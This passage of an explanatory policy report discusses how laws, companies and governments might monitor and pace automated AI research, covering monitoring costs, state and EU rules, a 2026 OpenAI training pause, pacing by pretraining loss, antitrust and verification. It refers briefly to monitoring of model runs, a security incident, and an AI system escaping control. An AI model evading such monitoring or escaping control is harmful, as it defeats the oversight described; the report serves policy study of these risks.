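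OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the cost of this monitoring at roughly 20% of the cost of the compute being monitored. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI did not monitor every training or test run in which models used tools.

### What the law requires

Most product laws apply when a company sells something, but an AI company could use a model in its own research for months without selling it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is unusual in covering such internal use. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and regularly send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's emergency services office. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers.

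These duties are light. The public can't obtain the risk summaries through a records request. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will require incident reports within 72 hours. Neither state requires permission to automate research or limits its speed.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from their most powerful general-purpose models, including risks from developing them. But it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. An explanatory passage in the Act indicates that its rules for such models don't cover purely internal uses if they aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that speeds up a company's research and never reaches a customer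 might therefore be exempt, even if its successors are not.

OpenAI says the law should require companies to disclose their progress towards recursive self-improvement. In June 2026 it proposed a federal framework with public safety policies, transparency reports and independent audits. The proposal would let companies delete trade secrets and security details from their reports. Toner and colleagues also favour disclosure rules.

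### The case for slowing down

By autumn 2026, leaders of the companies racing to build stronger AI were also asking for ways to slow down. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an essay in which OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. A week later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the leading companies to slow down together.

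More time would help if safety research or public institutions are falling behind, but it could also do harm by delaying stronger models, which can help defend against hackers and other AI systems. Kahn notes that Pachocki calls this defensive use the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly.

Critics also doubt the companies' motives. In June, days after filing confidential paperwork for a share offering, Anthropic first published its case for being able to pause. Nolan reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had previously accused the company of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning an attempt to use regulation against rivals. Anthropic denies this. A slowdown could protect whichever company was ahead when it began, so the rules would need careful design, but that doesn't show the danger is invented.

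### Checking that rivals have stopped

A company that pauses alone can lose its lead quickly. During a six-month pause, a rival advancing at twice the old pace would make as much progress as once took a year. SmarterX reports that open models are expected to match the strongest private ones after 6 to 12 months, so a long pause by one company would mainly change who led.

Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It acknowledges that verification is much harder than for missiles, because training runs are easier to hide than silos and the chips they use also have ordinary uses. Countries have built inspection regimes before, including for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but the inspection methods and the trust took decades to develop. Companies and governments would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what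 ends it, and who decides.

Pachocki has proposed pacing AI by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. At a loss of 2.3 in natural units, a model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among about ten equally likely ones. At a loss of 2.0, that number falls to about 7.4. Under Pachocki's plan, which Kaplan describes, each company would adopt common limits on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

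Loss is useful because a company can forecast it before a large training run. But two companies' figures are comparable only if they use the same test text and account for the different ways their models divide it into tokens. Loss also doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its model much better at research. Kaplan supports working on shared measures but says a complete system would have to make up for these weaknesses.

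American antitrust law is another obstacle because it generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) reports that Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work did not have to wait for one.

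Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Pachocki's plan might carry less legal risk than a joint pause because each company would adopt the limits on its own. A law that set the same limits for everyone would remove the need for companies to agree.

### What OpenAI's pause stopped

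From 20 July to 6 August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release while it strengthened its security and monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any AI development over safety. On 18 August, OpenAI said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and that many tasks involving Astra remained paused.

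Research continued during the pause because most of the computing power it restricted moved to other work. If a company stops work that uses a quarter of its chips and reassigns four-fifths of those chips, only 5% of its chips stand idle. The pause could still help if the chips moved to safer work, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety. But outsiders who measured only total chip use would hardly have noticed the pause.

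OpenAI's policy had committed it to pausing development of any model that posed a "Critical" risk until it had suitable safeguards. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra might have reached that level in hacking ability. It added restrictions for Astra instead of halting all work on it. Less than four weeks later it released GPT-6 Astra, having judged for itself that the safeguards were good enough.

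Other companies did not follow. Anthropic said its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, but agreement could be hard to reach, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

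### What governments are doing

The US government is trying to direct automated research as well as restrain it. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories with AI. Its goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, which would require growth of about 7% a year. That would be a large gain, but far less than the century of progress in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse think possible. The programme lets the government choose scientific problems, but gives it no control over how fast its private partners automate their own research.

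Trump has taken conflicting positions on restraining AI. He created a "Super Intelligence Force" in October to work on AI and said in November that he didn't mind guardrails. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which makes stronger legislation more likely. A bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

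The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that he gave no details. The channel could prevent one country from mistaking an escaped AI system for an attack, but it doesn't let either country check how fast the other is advancing in AI.

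Wider efforts are even less specific. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries on 23 November to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year. Earlier that month, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no common risk limits. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

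### One project, several companies or an international body

Governments that wanted more control could choose among several arrangements, each of which would give somebody different the power to stop.

| Arrangement | Who sets the pace | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | A government | It can secure and pause the work without worrying about domestic rivals | A few officials control the strongest AI, and other countries may race to match it |
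| Several regulated companies | Companies, within legal limits | No single group controls the best models, and rivals can expose each other's failures | Competition punishes caution, and regulators know less than the companies |
| An international body | Member states | A pause could bind rivals in different countries | Agreement is slow, and members may cheat |

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Such a project would end the race between American companies but create the concentration of power that *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about. Courts and legislators could oversee it, though secrecy would make that difficult. Leaving development to several companies would preserve more independent checks, provided that the law gives evaluators access that the companies can't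 withdraw in retaliation.

An international body could begin with few members. In Epoch AI's partial count, the United States and China had about 90% of the capacity of large AI computing clusters, so inspections in those two countries would cover most of that capacity. Coverage would shrink as training methods improved. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 90,000 chips today would take 10,000 in two years and about 1,100 in four. Inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites, or governments would have to use the time to prepare for many groups being able to build such a model.
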